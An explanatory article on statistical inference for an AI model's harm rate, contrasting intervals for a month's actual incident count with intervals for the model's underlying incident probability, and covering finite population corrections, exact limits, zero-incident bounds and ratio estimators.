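# Fixed or random incident counts in confidence intervals for a model's harm rate

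## What is a harm rate, and which count could be fixed or random?

A harm rate is the share of an AI model's outputs that count as harmful. The company behind a chatbot might compute one from a month of user conversations or from the model's responses to a set of test prompts. The numerator is the number of incidents, and the denominator is the number of units in which an incident could have occurred. A unit is one conversation, one turn (a single reply within a conversation) or one test response, and it counts as an incident if a grader (a model or classifier) judges it harmful under a stated definition. The choice of unit can change the rate a good deal. A ten-turn conversation with one harmful reply adds one incident in one unit if the company counts conversations, and one incident in ten units if it counts turns. Small rates are easier to read per 100,000 units, so 0.02% becomes 20 per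 100,000.

A company that grades only some of its conversations will usually get a rate a little above or below the rate for all of them. Statisticians describe the likely size of that difference with a standard error and a confidence interval, both of which need an estimand, the quantity that the interval should cover. The standard error is how much the estimate would typically vary if the random procedure behind the data were repeated many times (formally, the standard deviation of the estimate over those repetitions). A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a rule that would capture the estimand in about 95% of the repetitions. The term dates from Jerzy Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), in which he accepted that some intervals must miss and asked only that the analyst know how often. The 95% is therefore a property of the rule. *Bayes,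 buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* points out that non-statisticians tend to read it instead as the chance that a particular interval is right.

These definitions don't specify what gets repeated. We could imagine the company drawing a different sample from the same month of conversations, or the month itself happening again with the same model and the same kinds of users but different conversations. Both interpretations are reasonable, and they can give intervals of very different widths from the same data.

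"Harm rate" can mean the rate in the sample, the rate in the whole month, or the model's underlying tendency to produce incidents. Using one term for all three makes the difference easy to overlook. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), the British statistician R. A. Fisher complained that his colleagues used the same name for the true value they wanted to know and the figure they calculated from the data.

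### One month, two stages of chance

Suppose a model has N = 1,000,000 conversations in one month. Chance can enter at two stages. First, a process that includes the model, its users and their requests generates the conversations, and each conversation is an incident with some probability p. By the end of the month, K of the N conversations are incidents. Second, the company draws a simple random sample of n conversations for the grader. In a simple random sample, as Montaquila and Kalton define it in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, every possible set of n conversations has the same chance of selection. The grader finds k incidents in the sample.

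In the example used in the following sections, the company samples n = 200,000 conversations and finds k = 40 incidents, or 20 per 100,000. It later grades the other 800,000 and finds K = 200 incidents in the whole month, again 20 per 100,000. We assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes. Real samples rarely match the whole so exactly, but the match here keeps the estimate the same throughout, so that only the uncertainty around it changes.

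| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | population size: all conversations in the month | 1,000,000 |
| K | population count: all incidents in the month | 200 (known only after full grading) |
| K/N | finite-population rate | 20 per 100,000 |
| n | sample size | 200,000 |
| k | sample count | 40 |
| f = n/N | sampling fraction | 0.2 |
| p | superpopulation rate: the probability of an incident in the process | unknown |

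The number of incidents varied from week to week. Four weeks of 250,000 conversations each had 60, 25, 75 and 40 incidents, or 24, 10, 30 and 16 per 100,000 conversations.

The distance between the sample's rate and the model's tendency splits into two parts:

k/n − p = (k/n − K/N) + (K/N − p)

The first bracket is the sampling gap, the difference between the graded conversations and the whole month. It shrinks as the company grades more conversations and reaches zero when all N are graded. The second bracket is the gap between what happened in this one month and what the process tends to produce. Grading more of last month's conversations does not shrink it. An interval for K/N has to allow for only the first gap, while an interval for p has to allow for both.

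Now the question "is the incident count fixed or random?" turns out to be ambiguous, because there are two incident counts. The one the company has in hand, k = 40, is random on either reading. If last month's labels are fixed, k still depends on which 200,000 conversations the company happened to draw. If the labels are themselves outcomes of chance, k would vary even if the company always graded the same positions in the log. It is true that the company found 40 and that nothing will change that now, but every number is fixed once somebody has observed it. Randomness here concerns what would have happened in the imagined repetitions. The count that an analyst can treat as either fixed or random is K, the number of incidents in the full month. (The company chose n in advance and the logs give N, so both denominators are fixed here; a denominator that varies with the sample raises a problem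 of its own.)

### Chance in the selection, chance in the values

Design-based inference treats K as fixed. Each of the million conversations already has its label, 1 for an incident and 0 for anything else, and K/N is the average of those labels. Montaquila and Kalton accordingly treat the values as constants and only the selection of the sample as random. The approach goes back to Neyman, who was writing partly in reply to the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani. They had to choose which part of the 1921 census records Italy should keep, and deliberately picked 29 of 214 districts so that the sample would match the national averages on seven known characteristics. It did, but it often matched poorly on other characteristics. Neyman argued for random selection because it lets the analyst know how often the intervals will miss the true value, whatever the population looks like and however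 its values arose. He also wrote that there is no room for standard errors "where there is no random variation or random sampling." An analyst who treats the month as fixed and grades every conversation in it therefore has no uncertainty left, except about grading mistakes. Sterba (2009), in *Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations*, describes the same property for any perfect census.

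Model-based inference treats the labels themselves as outcomes of a random process, so K is random too. The idea comes from Fisher, who proposed regarding any set of data as a random sample from a "hypothetical infinite population" of everything the same causes could have produced. He gave the example of a die. Saying that a five has probability one-sixth is a claim about an infinite number of throws with the die in its original condition, and it does not promise exactly one million fives in six million throws. Similarly, p is the share of incidents in an endless run of conversations with the model and its users as they were last month. Because the randomness is assumed, the method does not require a random sample. *Readability of U.S. food handler training materials* is a current example. It covers 14 food-safety guides found through a systematic search, treats them as products of the way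 public health authorities draft such documents, and gives intervals for that drafting process. This is reasonable only if the 14 guides do not differ systematically from others the same process would produce. A harm rate needs a similar assumption, but a deployed model and its users are much less stable than a die. Weekly counts of 25 and 75 from equal numbers of conversations, for instance, are hard to reconcile with a single, unchanging p.

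In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus explains the contrast using soil surveys. A design-based analyst considers the one real population and all the samples that the selection procedure could have drawn from it. A model-based analyst considers the one sample in hand and all the populations that the model could have generated. Here, those populations are imagined months, only one of which took place. Statisticians call the collection of populations a superpopulation, so p is called the superpopulation rate.

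Both schools accept random sampling. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) note that Fisher and Neyman both used randomization, though in different ways, and Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, does not object to random samples. For Royall, the schools differ over whether inference rests on the probability model or the sampling plan.

Royall's main example also shows that a model-based analyst can estimate a finite-population total. He had data on 32 hospitals, which together discharged 3.1 patients per bed in one month. He would predict about 1,240 discharges for an unobserved hospital with 400 beds, and to estimate the total for all hospitals he would add such predictions to the discharges already counted. Similarly, in the month of conversations, the grader found 40 incidents in 200,000 conversations and a model with constant p predicts about 160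 in the 800,000 ungraded ones, so the estimated total is 200. Using a model therefore doesn't commit the analyst to p as the estimand. Little (2012), in *Calibrated Bayes, an Alternative Inferential Paradigm for Official Statistics*, makes the same point about Bayesian models, where the uncertainty about a finite-population quantity falls to zero as the sampling fraction approaches one.

Random selection lets an analyst generalize from the graded conversations to the rest of last month's, since any of them could have entered the sample. As Sterba explains, it does not support conclusions about anything outside that population. To use last month's conversations to draw conclusions about p or next month, an analyst has to assume something about the process, even if only that it stays the same.

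### Two questions about the same month

Someone at the company might ask how many incidents occurred last month. The estimand is then K, or K/N as a rate. The estimate from the sample alone is 40/0.2 = 200, and after full grading the count is known to be 200. The company needs this count if it must contact the people affected or account for the month to a regulator.

Someone else might ask how prone the model is to such incidents, which makes p the estimand. The estimate is again 20 per 100,000, whether it comes from the sample or from the full month. But even grading every conversation in the month only estimates p, because the same process, with the same p, could have produced 190 incidents or 215. A team deciding whether a new version of the model is safer than the old one needs an estimate of p for each version, because neither will face last month's conversations again.

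Chambers, Steel and colleagues, in *Maximum Likelihood Theory for Sample Surveys*, call a question about the realised values enumerative and one about the process that generated them analytic. Brus illustrates the difference with a simulated field of 100 points, whose values come from a model with a known mean of 10. As the sample grows from 10 points to all 100, the variance of the sample mean falls to zero as an estimate of the field's own mean, but is still 0.0509 as an estimate of the model's mean. The remaining variance reflects how much the mean varies between the fields the model could generate. When Brus generated 10,000 such fields, the variance of their means was 0.0513.

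Experts disagree about which question people usually want answered. Korn and Graubard (1998) write in *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters* that scientific applications are usually concerned with the process, and that variance formulas with a finite population correction (a factor of 1 − f, which shrinks the variance when the sample is a large part of the population) are inappropriate in that case. Brus, however, cannot think of a case in observational research where anyone would want the superpopulation mean. He makes exceptions for experiments, which compare the effects of treatments, and for data collected over time, where the mean of one bounded period may be of less interest. Harm rates often fall under one of these exceptions, since companies compare versions of a model and follow the rate from month to month. The second question, about the process, is therefore more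 relevant here than in a soil survey, but a company that has to report how many incidents it had in March is still asking the first, about what happened.

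## How do the two intervals differ for a simple random sample?

For a simple random sample, the interval for the finite-population rate K/N is √(1 − f) times as wide as the interval for the superpopulation rate p, where f = n/N is the known sampling fraction. In the running example, the company grades 20% of the month, so the interval for K/N is about 11% narrower.

### The variance when the month is fixed

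The variance S² of the month's 0-and-1 labels is the sum of their squared distances from K/N, divided by N − 1. This is almost exactly (K/N)(1 − K/N), or about 0.0002 in the example. Some textbooks divide by N instead. *Unifying Design-Based and Model-Based Sampling Theory* (O'Neill, 2024) argues for N − 1, but with a million conversations the two versions differ by one part in a million.

Suppose first that the company drew its conversations with replacement, so that the same one could come up twice. The draws would be independent, and the variance of k/n would be S²/n (again to within one part in a million). A simple random sample never picks a conversation twice. Once an incident is in the sample, there is one fewer left to find, which makes the next draw slightly less likely to be an incident. O'Neill gives the variance of a single draw as (N − 1)S²/N and the covariance between any two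 draws as −S²/N. (The covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and a negative one means that they tend to move in opposite directions.) The variance of k/n is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var(k/n, month fixed) = [n(N − 1)S²/N − n(n − 1)S²/N] / n² = (1 − n/N) S²/n = (1 − f) S²/n

The factor 1 − f is the finite population correction. When n = N, the covariances cancel the variances completely, because a company that grades everything always finds k = K.

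### Adding the month's own variation

Under the simplest assumptions about the process, each conversation independently has the same probability p of being an incident. The count K then varies from one imagined month to the next, and K/N has variance p(1 − p)/N. Since S² estimates p(1 − p) without bias, S²/N is an unbiased estimate of this variance.

The sampling gap, k/n − K/N, and the month's own gap, K/N − p, are uncorrelated, because a simple random sample is right on average whichever month it comes from. Their variances therefore add up:

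(1 − f) S²/n + S²/N = S²/n − S²/N + S²/N = S²/n

The second step works because f/n = 1/N. The superpopulation variance is thus the textbook formula without the correction. It does not contain N because, under these assumptions, the 200,000 graded conversations are independent draws from the process. The company could estimate p just as precisely if the other 800,000 had never taken place.

In the example, with rates measured in incidents per 100,000, the sampling part of the variance is 8 and the month's part is 2, for a total of 10. The standard errors are the square roots, about 2.8 per 100,000 for K/N and 3.2 for p. After full grading, the sampling part is zero, so the standard error is zero for K/N and √2, or about 1.4, for p.

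Korn and Graubard confirm that omitting the finite population correction gives correct superpopulation inference for simple random samples, but not for stratified ones. Graubard and Korn (2002) warn in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys* that, with clusters, the standard formulas can be seriously inadequate even when the sampling fraction is small.

Two recent papers on choosing which records to label keep the same two parts separate. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, use a machine-learning model's predictions to pick the most informative records, which can make the sampling part smaller than in a simple random sample. For the superpopulation mean, they then add back a term equal to the process variance divided by N. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, find that this term is the same under every sampling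 design they compare. The company's standard error for p therefore cannot fall below 1.4 per 100,000, however it chooses which of last month's conversations to label.

Whether the formula needs the finite-population correction depends on the estimand, not on whether the analyst treats the population's values as fixed or random. O'Neill derives the variance of the difference between the sample mean and the population mean under both treatments. The correction appears each time, and both derivations give the same confidence interval for the finite-population mean.

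### How much the correction matters

The table shows the standard errors, in incidents per 100,000, for a month of 1,000,000 conversations and a rate of 20 per 100,000. The last column gives the approximate chance that a nominal 95% interval for K/N contains p.

| Share graded (f) | Standard error for K/N | Standard error for p | Ratio of widths, √(1 − f) | Chance of containing p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
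| 1% | 14.07 | 14.14 | 0.995 | 95% |
| 5% | 6.16 | 6.32 | 0.975 | 94% |
| 10% | 4.24 | 4.47 | 0.949 | 94% |
| 20% | 2.83 | 3.16 | 0.894 | 92% |
| 50% | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.707 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1.49 | 0.316 | 46% |
| 100% | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0% |

A company that grades 1% of its traffic can ignore the difference between the two intervals. *Population Totals and Sampling Rates* (2022), part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, allows analysts to leave out the finite population correction when the sampling fraction is fairly small. The difference is noticeable but modest at 20%, and large from about 50% upwards.

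Wrongly omitting the correction is a less serious mistake than wrongly applying it. If an analyst omits it but describes the result as an interval for K/N, the interval is too wide. At f = 0.2, it would contain K/N about 97% of the time instead of 95%. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (Ding, Li and Miratrix, 2017) reports a similar result for randomized experiments, where the superpopulation formula gives a standard error that is either right for the finite population or too large. If an analyst applies the correction and then makes claims about p, the interval is too narrow, and the error grows as the company grades more.

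The mistake is also easy to make without noticing. Under two of its variance estimation methods, SAS applies the correction only if the analyst enters the sampling rate or the population total. Filling in one optional field therefore changes the estimand but leaves the point estimate unchanged.

### Exact limits for small counts

The intervals so far have been the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. This approximation is good when there are many incidents but poor when there are few, because a count cannot go below zero and, when incidents are rare, its distribution has a longer upper tail. Exact methods avoid the approximation by using the distribution of the count itself.

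For K, the relevant distribution is the hypergeometric, which describes draws without replacement from a population with a fixed number of special items. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, state it in a form that becomes, in the notation used here:

P(k incidents in the sample) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To get a 95% interval, the analyst rules out each value of K that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed k, or less than a 2.5% chance of one as low. In the example, this rules out 148 incidents in the month as too few to make 40 or more in the sample likely enough, and 265 as too many to make 40 or fewer likely enough. The values from 149 to 264 remain, so the interval for K/N runs from 14.9 to 26.4 per 100,000.

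The method for p is the same, except that the sample count follows the binomial distribution, which describes n independent trials with the same probability. This gives the Clopper–Pearson limits, published in 1934. When incidents are rare, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same limits and is simpler, because it needs only the expected number of incidents, np. For a count of 40, the Poisson limits on the expected number are 28.6 and 54.5. Dividing by the sample size of 200,000 gives limits on p of 14.3 and 27.2 per 100,000.

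| Method | Estimand | 95% limits per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with the correction | K/N | 14.5 to 25.5 |
| Hypergeometric | K/N | 14.9 to 26.4 |
| Normal, without the correction | p | 13.8 to 26.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson or Poisson | p | 14.3 to 27.2 |

The exact limits are a little higher than the normal ones because of the longer upper tail. The ratio of the exact widths is about 0.89, which matches √(1 − f). With 40 incidents, the choice of estimand and the choice of method each move the limits by roughly one incident per 100,000 or less.

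An interval is "exact" here if it has at least a 95% chance of containing the estimand, whatever the estimand's true value. The chance is usually higher than 95%, because counts are whole numbers and the tail probabilities rarely add up to exactly 5%. Statisticians have therefore looked for narrower exact intervals. Wang (2015), in *Exact Optimal Confidence Intervals for Hypergeometric Parameters*, derived the smallest possible one-sided intervals for K. For two-sided intervals, Bartroff and colleagues find, for each K, the shortest range of sample counts with a total probability of at least 95%. The interval then consists of every K whose range includes the observed count. This can leave gaps in the interval, so they shift some of the ranges to close them. The resulting intervals have the smallest average size possible for an exact method.

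### When the normal approximation fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested how often various intervals contain the true value when a language model is evaluated on few questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each of the 80,000 simulated evaluations, they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

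At the smaller sizes, the normal intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have, as did bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true rate too often and were wider than necessary. Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval performed best, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. The Wilson interval is an approximate method that computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. In the running example, the Wilson interval for p is 14.7 to 27.2 per 100,000, slightly narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval.

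All of these simulations treat the answers as draws from a process with a fixed success rate, so they are about p. The events they simulate are also far more common than most harms. The highest fixed success rate Bowyer and colleagues used was 95%, and the corresponding failure rate of 5% is 250 times the rate in the running example. They warn in their title against the normal approximation below "a few hundred datapoints", and they consider it adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. That threshold is much too low for rare incidents, where the number of incidents matters more than the number of conversations. At a rate of 20 per 100,000, a sample of 5,000 conversations contains one incident on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. In those samples the normal interval is a single point at zero, so it misses p at least 37% of the time.

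Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with a test set of 142,404 real credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. They labelled 2.5% of the set, or about 3,560 transactions, so a uniform random sample would include between five and six frauds on average. Nominal 95% intervals from uniform sampling contained the true rate 92.1% of the time. Three methods that used a model's predictions to choose the transactions did much worse, at 63.4%, 64.6% and 82.0%. Wu and colleagues say the likely reason is that the model was confidently wrong about some of the frauds. It gave 39 of the 223 a fraud probability below 1%, so these methods seldom selected them. When a sample missed those frauds, both the estimated rate and its standard error were too low. A company that uses a classifier to choose which conversations to review could easily have the same problem with incidents the classifier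 misses.

### When the sample contains no incidents

Suppose the company grades a random n = 5,000 of N = 10,000 conversations and finds k = 0 incidents. The estimated rate is zero, and so is its estimated standard error, with or without the correction. The useful quantity is then a one-sided upper limit, the largest value that the data do not rule out at the 95% level.

On the finite-population reading, any incidents in the set must be among the 5,000 ungraded conversations. Each incident had about a one-in-two chance of being left out of the sample. The probability that the sample would miss every incident is about 1/16, or 6.2%, if there were four, and about 1/32, or 3.1%, if there were five. The upper limit is the largest count for which this probability is at least 5%, so it is K = 4, a rate of 0.04%.

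On the superpopulation reading, if each conversation independently has probability p of an incident, the chance of no incidents in 5,000 conversations is (1 − p)^5,000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.06%, which is therefore the 95% upper limit. The rule of three gives roughly the same result, since it puts the 95% upper limit after n trials without an event at about 3/n. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and a one-sided version of it gives almost the same limit.

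The gap between 0.04% and 0.06% is partly due to rounding, since K has to be a whole number. Without rounding, the finite limit would be about 4.3 incidents per 10,000, compared with 6.0 for p. The ratio of the two, 0.72, is close to √0.5, but the square-root rule comes from standard errors, which neither limit uses. Analysts should also check whether their software reports one-sided or two-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in the upper tail, which raises the limits here to 5 incidents (0.05%) for K and 0.074% for p.

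*When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample* (Wright, 1990) proves that, after a sample with no incidents, the confidence in declaring the whole set free of incidents cannot exceed the sampling fraction f. Suppose the set contains exactly one incident. The sample misses it with probability 1 − f, so a rule of declaring the set clean after every clean sample is wrong with probability 1 − f. If the company grades half of the conversations and finds no incidents, it can be at most 50% confident that there are none in the rest. To reach 95% confidence, it would have to grade 9,500 of the 10,000 and find none. *A simple algorithm for tighter exact upper confidence bounds with rare attributes* (Wright, 1997) describes growing pressure on sampling statisticians to declare populations free, or nearly free, of something undesirable after finding little or none of it in a sample.

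The same argument explains why the chance that the normal interval with the correction contains K/N can be as low as n/N, whatever confidence level the analyst chooses. *Some Remarks on Sprop*, a software note on intervals for proportions, credits this finding to Wang.

If the population contains only one incident, a share 1 − f of all samples do not include it, and each of those gives a zero-width interval at zero.

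If the company then grades the other 5,000 conversations and again finds no incidents, K is zero and so is the upper limit for K/N. The upper limit for p only halves, to 0.03%, because a process with that rate would still produce 10,000 conversations without an incident about one time in twenty.

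## What if the denominator also comes from the sample?

When the sample also determines the denominator, the harm rate is one random count divided by another, and its standard error depends on how the two counts vary together. For the rate within a subgroup, the usual formula for this ratio gives practically the same standard error as treating the denominator as fixed.

In the examples so far, the company chose n in advance, but many harm rates have a denominator that depends on the sample. Suppose the company wants the harm rate in medical conversations, but its logs don't record which conversations are medical. It draws a simple random sample of 1,000 conversations of all kinds, and the grader decides which are medical and which of those are harmful. Another sample would contain a different number of medical conversations. Similarly, if a company samples conversations but reports harm per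 turn, the denominator is however many turns those conversations contain.

In both cases the estimate is a ratio estimator, meaning one sample total divided by another. Each sampled conversation adds x units to the denominator and y incidents to the numerator. For the medical rate, x is 1 for a medical conversation and 0 for any other, and y is 1 only if the conversation is both medical and harmful. For harm per turn, x is the number of turns and y is the number of harmful ones.

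### The variance of a ratio

Let R be the ratio of total y to total x among all N conversations, and let r be the same ratio in the sample. Writing ȳ and x̄ for the sample means, the error in r is

r − R = ȳ/x̄ − R = (ȳ − Rx̄)/x̄

The top of the last fraction is the sample mean of d = y − Rx. This residual is the difference between the incidents a conversation has and the number we would expect from its size. The residuals average exactly zero over the whole population. The bottom of the fraction, x̄, varies from sample to sample, but in a large sample it is close to the population mean X̄. Linearisation means replacing x̄ with X̄, which turns the error into an ordinary sample mean divided by a constant. The variance formula for a simple random sample then applies to the residuals:

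Var(r) ≈ (1 − f) S_d² / (n X̄²)

Here S_d² is the variance of the residuals. In practice the analyst doesn't know R or X̄ and uses r and x̄ instead. Pitblado (2006), in *Variance of ratio estimator*, describes the equivalent calculation in Stata, which divides each residual by the estimated total of x and puts the result into its formula for the variance of a total. Knaub, in *Comparison of Model-Based to Design-Based Ratio Estimators*, complains that textbooks often don't make clear enough that the variable of interest is y − Rx rather than y.

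A ratio estimator also has a small bias, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't generally give an unbiased result. The bias equals −Cov(r, x̄)/X̄. Since no correlation can exceed 1 in size, the bias divided by r's standard error is at most the relative standard error of x̄ (its standard error divided by its mean). If that relative standard error is 6%, the bias is at most 6% of r's standard error. Harm per turn is biased in this way if long conversations are more or less harmful per turn than short ones. The medical rate is unbiased as long as the sample contains at least one medical conversation. Deming (1976), in *On Variances of Estimators of a Total Population*, explains that among all samples with the same number of subgroup members, the subgroup's sample mean is right on average.

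### Ten harmful conversations among 200 medical ones

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 sampled conversations are medical and 10 of those are harmful, so r is 5%. We leave out the finite population correction for now. The 10 harmful conversations have residuals of 0.95, the other 190 medical ones have residuals of −0.05, and the 800 non-medical ones have residuals of zero. The squared residuals add up to 9.5, so the standard error is √9.5/200, or 1.54 percentage points.

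A binomial calculation that treats the 200 as fixed gives √(0.05 × 0.95/200), which is also 1.54 points. The two results always agree for a subgroup rate, apart from a factor of about n/(n − 1) in the variance, because conversations outside the subgroup contribute nothing to the sum. As Deming puts it, the subgroup behaves very nearly as if the company had separated it beforehand and sampled 200 conversations from it.

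Suppose instead that only the numerator varies, because the company knows from another source that exactly 20% of the month's conversations are medical. It could estimate the number of harmful medical conversations from the sample and divide by the known number of medical ones. A count of 10 in 1,000 has a standard error of 3.15, and dividing by 200 (20% of 1,000) gives 1.57 points. This is slightly larger than the ratio's standard error, even though the company has used the true denominator. If 100 of the 200 medical conversations were harmful, the gap would be much wider, with a standard error of 3.5 points for the ratio and 4.7 with the known denominator.

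Relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean, explains both results. The relative variance of a ratio is approximately the numerator's relative variance plus the denominator's, minus twice their relative covariance.

| | 10 harmful | 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Relative variance of the harmful count | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| Relative variance of the medical count | 0.004 | 0.004 |
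| Twice the relative covariance | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Relative variance of the ratio | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Standard error of the ratio (points) | 1.54 | 3.54 |
| Standard error if only the numerator varies (points) | 1.57 | 4.74 |

A sample with unusually many medical conversations also tends to have unusually many harmful ones, and dividing the harmful count by the medical count cancels this shared variation. When harm is rare, the shared variation is tiny compared with the random variation that gives one sample 7 harmful conversations and another 13. But it accounts for almost half of the harmful count's variance when half of the medical conversations are harmful.

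Harm per turn needs more care because harmful turns can cluster in a few conversations. Suppose 500 of the sampled conversations have 2 turns and 500 have 18, for a total of 10,000 turns, of which 10 are harmful. If the harmful turns are in ten different long conversations, the linearised standard error is 0.031 percentage points, almost the same as for a binomial with 10,000 fixed turns (0.032). If they are in two long conversations with five each, the linearised standard error rises to 0.071. The increase comes from this clustering, which affects the residuals but is ignored in a binomial calculation on turns. The variation in the number of turns matters very little in either case.

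The number of sampled conversations can also be random. A company might keep each conversation independently with a probability of 1% and grade those it keeps. Deming compares this procedure with a sample of fixed size. A random sample size can considerably increase the variance of an estimated total. His figures for revenue from freight shipments imply an increase of 6% to 36%, and the increase would be 25% for the number of medical conversations in our example. It would be only 0.02% for the total number of incidents at 20 per 100,000. For a ratio, the linearised formula gives the same variance under both procedures, because a sample that is too large inflates both the numerator and the denominator.

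### Pinterest's two estimators

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. If post j had C_j views, and Y_j is 1 for a violating post and 0 otherwise, the estimand is

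R = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

Both sums cover everything people viewed that day, so this is a finite-population rate. A violating post counts once for each view, so one that nobody saw doesn't count.

A simple random sample of posts would mostly consist of harmless posts with few views. Pinterest instead gives each post a weight

w_j = C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε)

where s_j is a risk score from a machine-learning model, and ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. In production both are 1, so a post with twice the views is twice as likely to be drawn, and the same is roughly true of one with twice the score. The small constant ε ensures that every post has some chance of selection. The probability q_j that a given draw picks post j is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A language model then labels the sampled posts. The risk score affects only the selection, and the estimator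 undoes that effect by dividing each sampled post's contribution by q_j.

The same daily sample also provides rates for segments, such as views in one country or on the search page. Let x be a sampled post's views in the segment, and let y equal x if the post violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. With n draws, Dobi and colleagues use one of two estimators:

- If the logs give the segment's total views D, the estimate is (1/n) Σ (y/q) divided by D.
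- If they don't, as can happen with a breakdown that someone requests on the spot, the estimate is Σ (y/q) divided by Σ (x/q).

The first has a known denominator and the second is a ratio estimator. A company that relies on its grader to identify medical conversations can only use the second. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Pinterest system that estimates rates separately for each arm of an experiment, using that arm's logged views as the denominator. In one experiment, a filter reduced a category's share of views from 3.61% (95% interval 3.40% to 3.82%) to 2.91% (2.72% to 3.10%).

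Dobi and colleagues compute their intervals from the linearised variance with weighted residuals, (y − r̂x)/q, where r̂ is the estimated rate. They say the same construction applies to each segment. This construction is right for the ratio estimator, but when the denominator is known, only y/q varies, so the variance should come from y/q alone. The two variances usually differ little when violations are rare.

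Unequal probabilities can also make the ratio less precise than an estimate with a known denominator, the reverse of the medical example. If Pinterest sampled by views alone, every draw would add the same amount to the estimated total of all views, so that total would always be correct. Once the risk score affects selection, a sample that happens to contain many high-score posts will tend to contain more violations. But those posts were likely to be selected and so have small weights, which makes the estimated total of views too low. The numerator then tends to be too high when the denominator is too low, and both errors push the ratio up. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population in which 0.5% of posts violate the policy, with average risk scores of 0.8 for violating posts and 0.2 for the rest. For that population, the formulas imply that the ratio's standard error is about 3% larger than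 with a known denominator.

That loss is small compared with the gain from using the scores. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the interval about 46% narrower, because the share of violating posts in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. Raising γ to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

### Should the analyst treat the achieved denominator as fixed?

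The grader found 200 medical conversations, but it could have found 180 or 220. The British statistician James Durbin argued in 1969 that an analyst who knows the actual sample size should not average over sizes that might have occurred. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, so the standard error should reflect the sample the company has. Statisticians call this conditioning on the achieved size.

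The same issue came up in post-stratification, where the analyst sorts a sample into groups after drawing it and weights each group by its known share of the population. Some survey statisticians calculated the variance for the group sizes they had obtained, and others averaged over all possible group sizes. Royall credits Holt and Smith (1979) with making clear the need to condition on the group sizes obtained.

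Royall also describes a case where averaging hid a real problem. Survey statisticians could not decide between two variance estimators for the ratio, one using the population mean X̄ in the formula above and the other using the sample mean x̄. Suppose the company expects 200 medical conversations in its sample but gets 180, of which 9 are harmful. Dividing by the actual 180 gives a standard error of 1.62 points, while dividing by the expected 200 gives 1.46, which is too small. If it gets 220, of which 11 are harmful, dividing by 220 gives 1.47, while dividing by 200 gives 1.62, which is too large. These errors roughly cancel over many samples, so earlier comparisons that reported only averages missed them. In the early 1980s, Royall and Cumberland separated the samples by their value of x̄ and found that intervals from the more popular estimator were too wide in some samples and too narrow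 in others. The formulas that Stata and Pinterest use both divide by the total estimated from the sample, which avoids this error.

Even when samples are reasonably large, intervals can have the right coverage over all samples but the wrong coverage among samples with certain characteristics. *Conditional Properties of Some Estimators in Stratified Sampling* shows this with theory and a simulated survey of iron and steel foundries.

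Design-based statisticians can accept much of this without adopting a model. If a simple random sample contains 200 medical conversations, those 200 are a simple random sample of the month's medical conversations, so the conditional standard error follows from the selection alone. Rao (1985), in *Conditional inference in survey sampling*, argues for conditioning from within survey practice and works through examples with random sample sizes, including their difficulties. In general, it is hard to decide what to condition on, because the analyst could also use the share of long conversations or of new users, and each choice can give a different standard error.

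The company may also want to estimate the total number of harmful medical conversations in the month without knowing how many medical conversations there were. If its sample happens to contain 220 medical conversations when 200 would be typical, the estimated total will be about 10% too high on average. A standard error that treats the 220 as fixed leaves out this error. For a subgroup total, Deming therefore uses the average variance over all possible samples.

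Casady, Dorfman and Wang, in *Confidence Intervals for Sub-Domain Parameters When the Sub-Domain Sample Size Is Random*, found problems with both approaches when they estimated totals for occupations from a survey of employers. With 353 establishments in the sample, standard 95% intervals contained the true total only 75% to 85% of the time, and the size of the error depended strongly on how many sampled establishments employed people in that occupation. But in tests on an artificial population, intervals that treated the subgroup's share of the sample as its true share sometimes had what they called "abominable coverage." A compromise did better, with coverage somewhat above the nominal level. It kept the usual variance but replaced 1.96 with a larger multiplier based on the number of subgroup members in the sample. That multiplier is 2.78 for a sample with five medical conversations, but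 with 200 it is 1.97, a negligible change.

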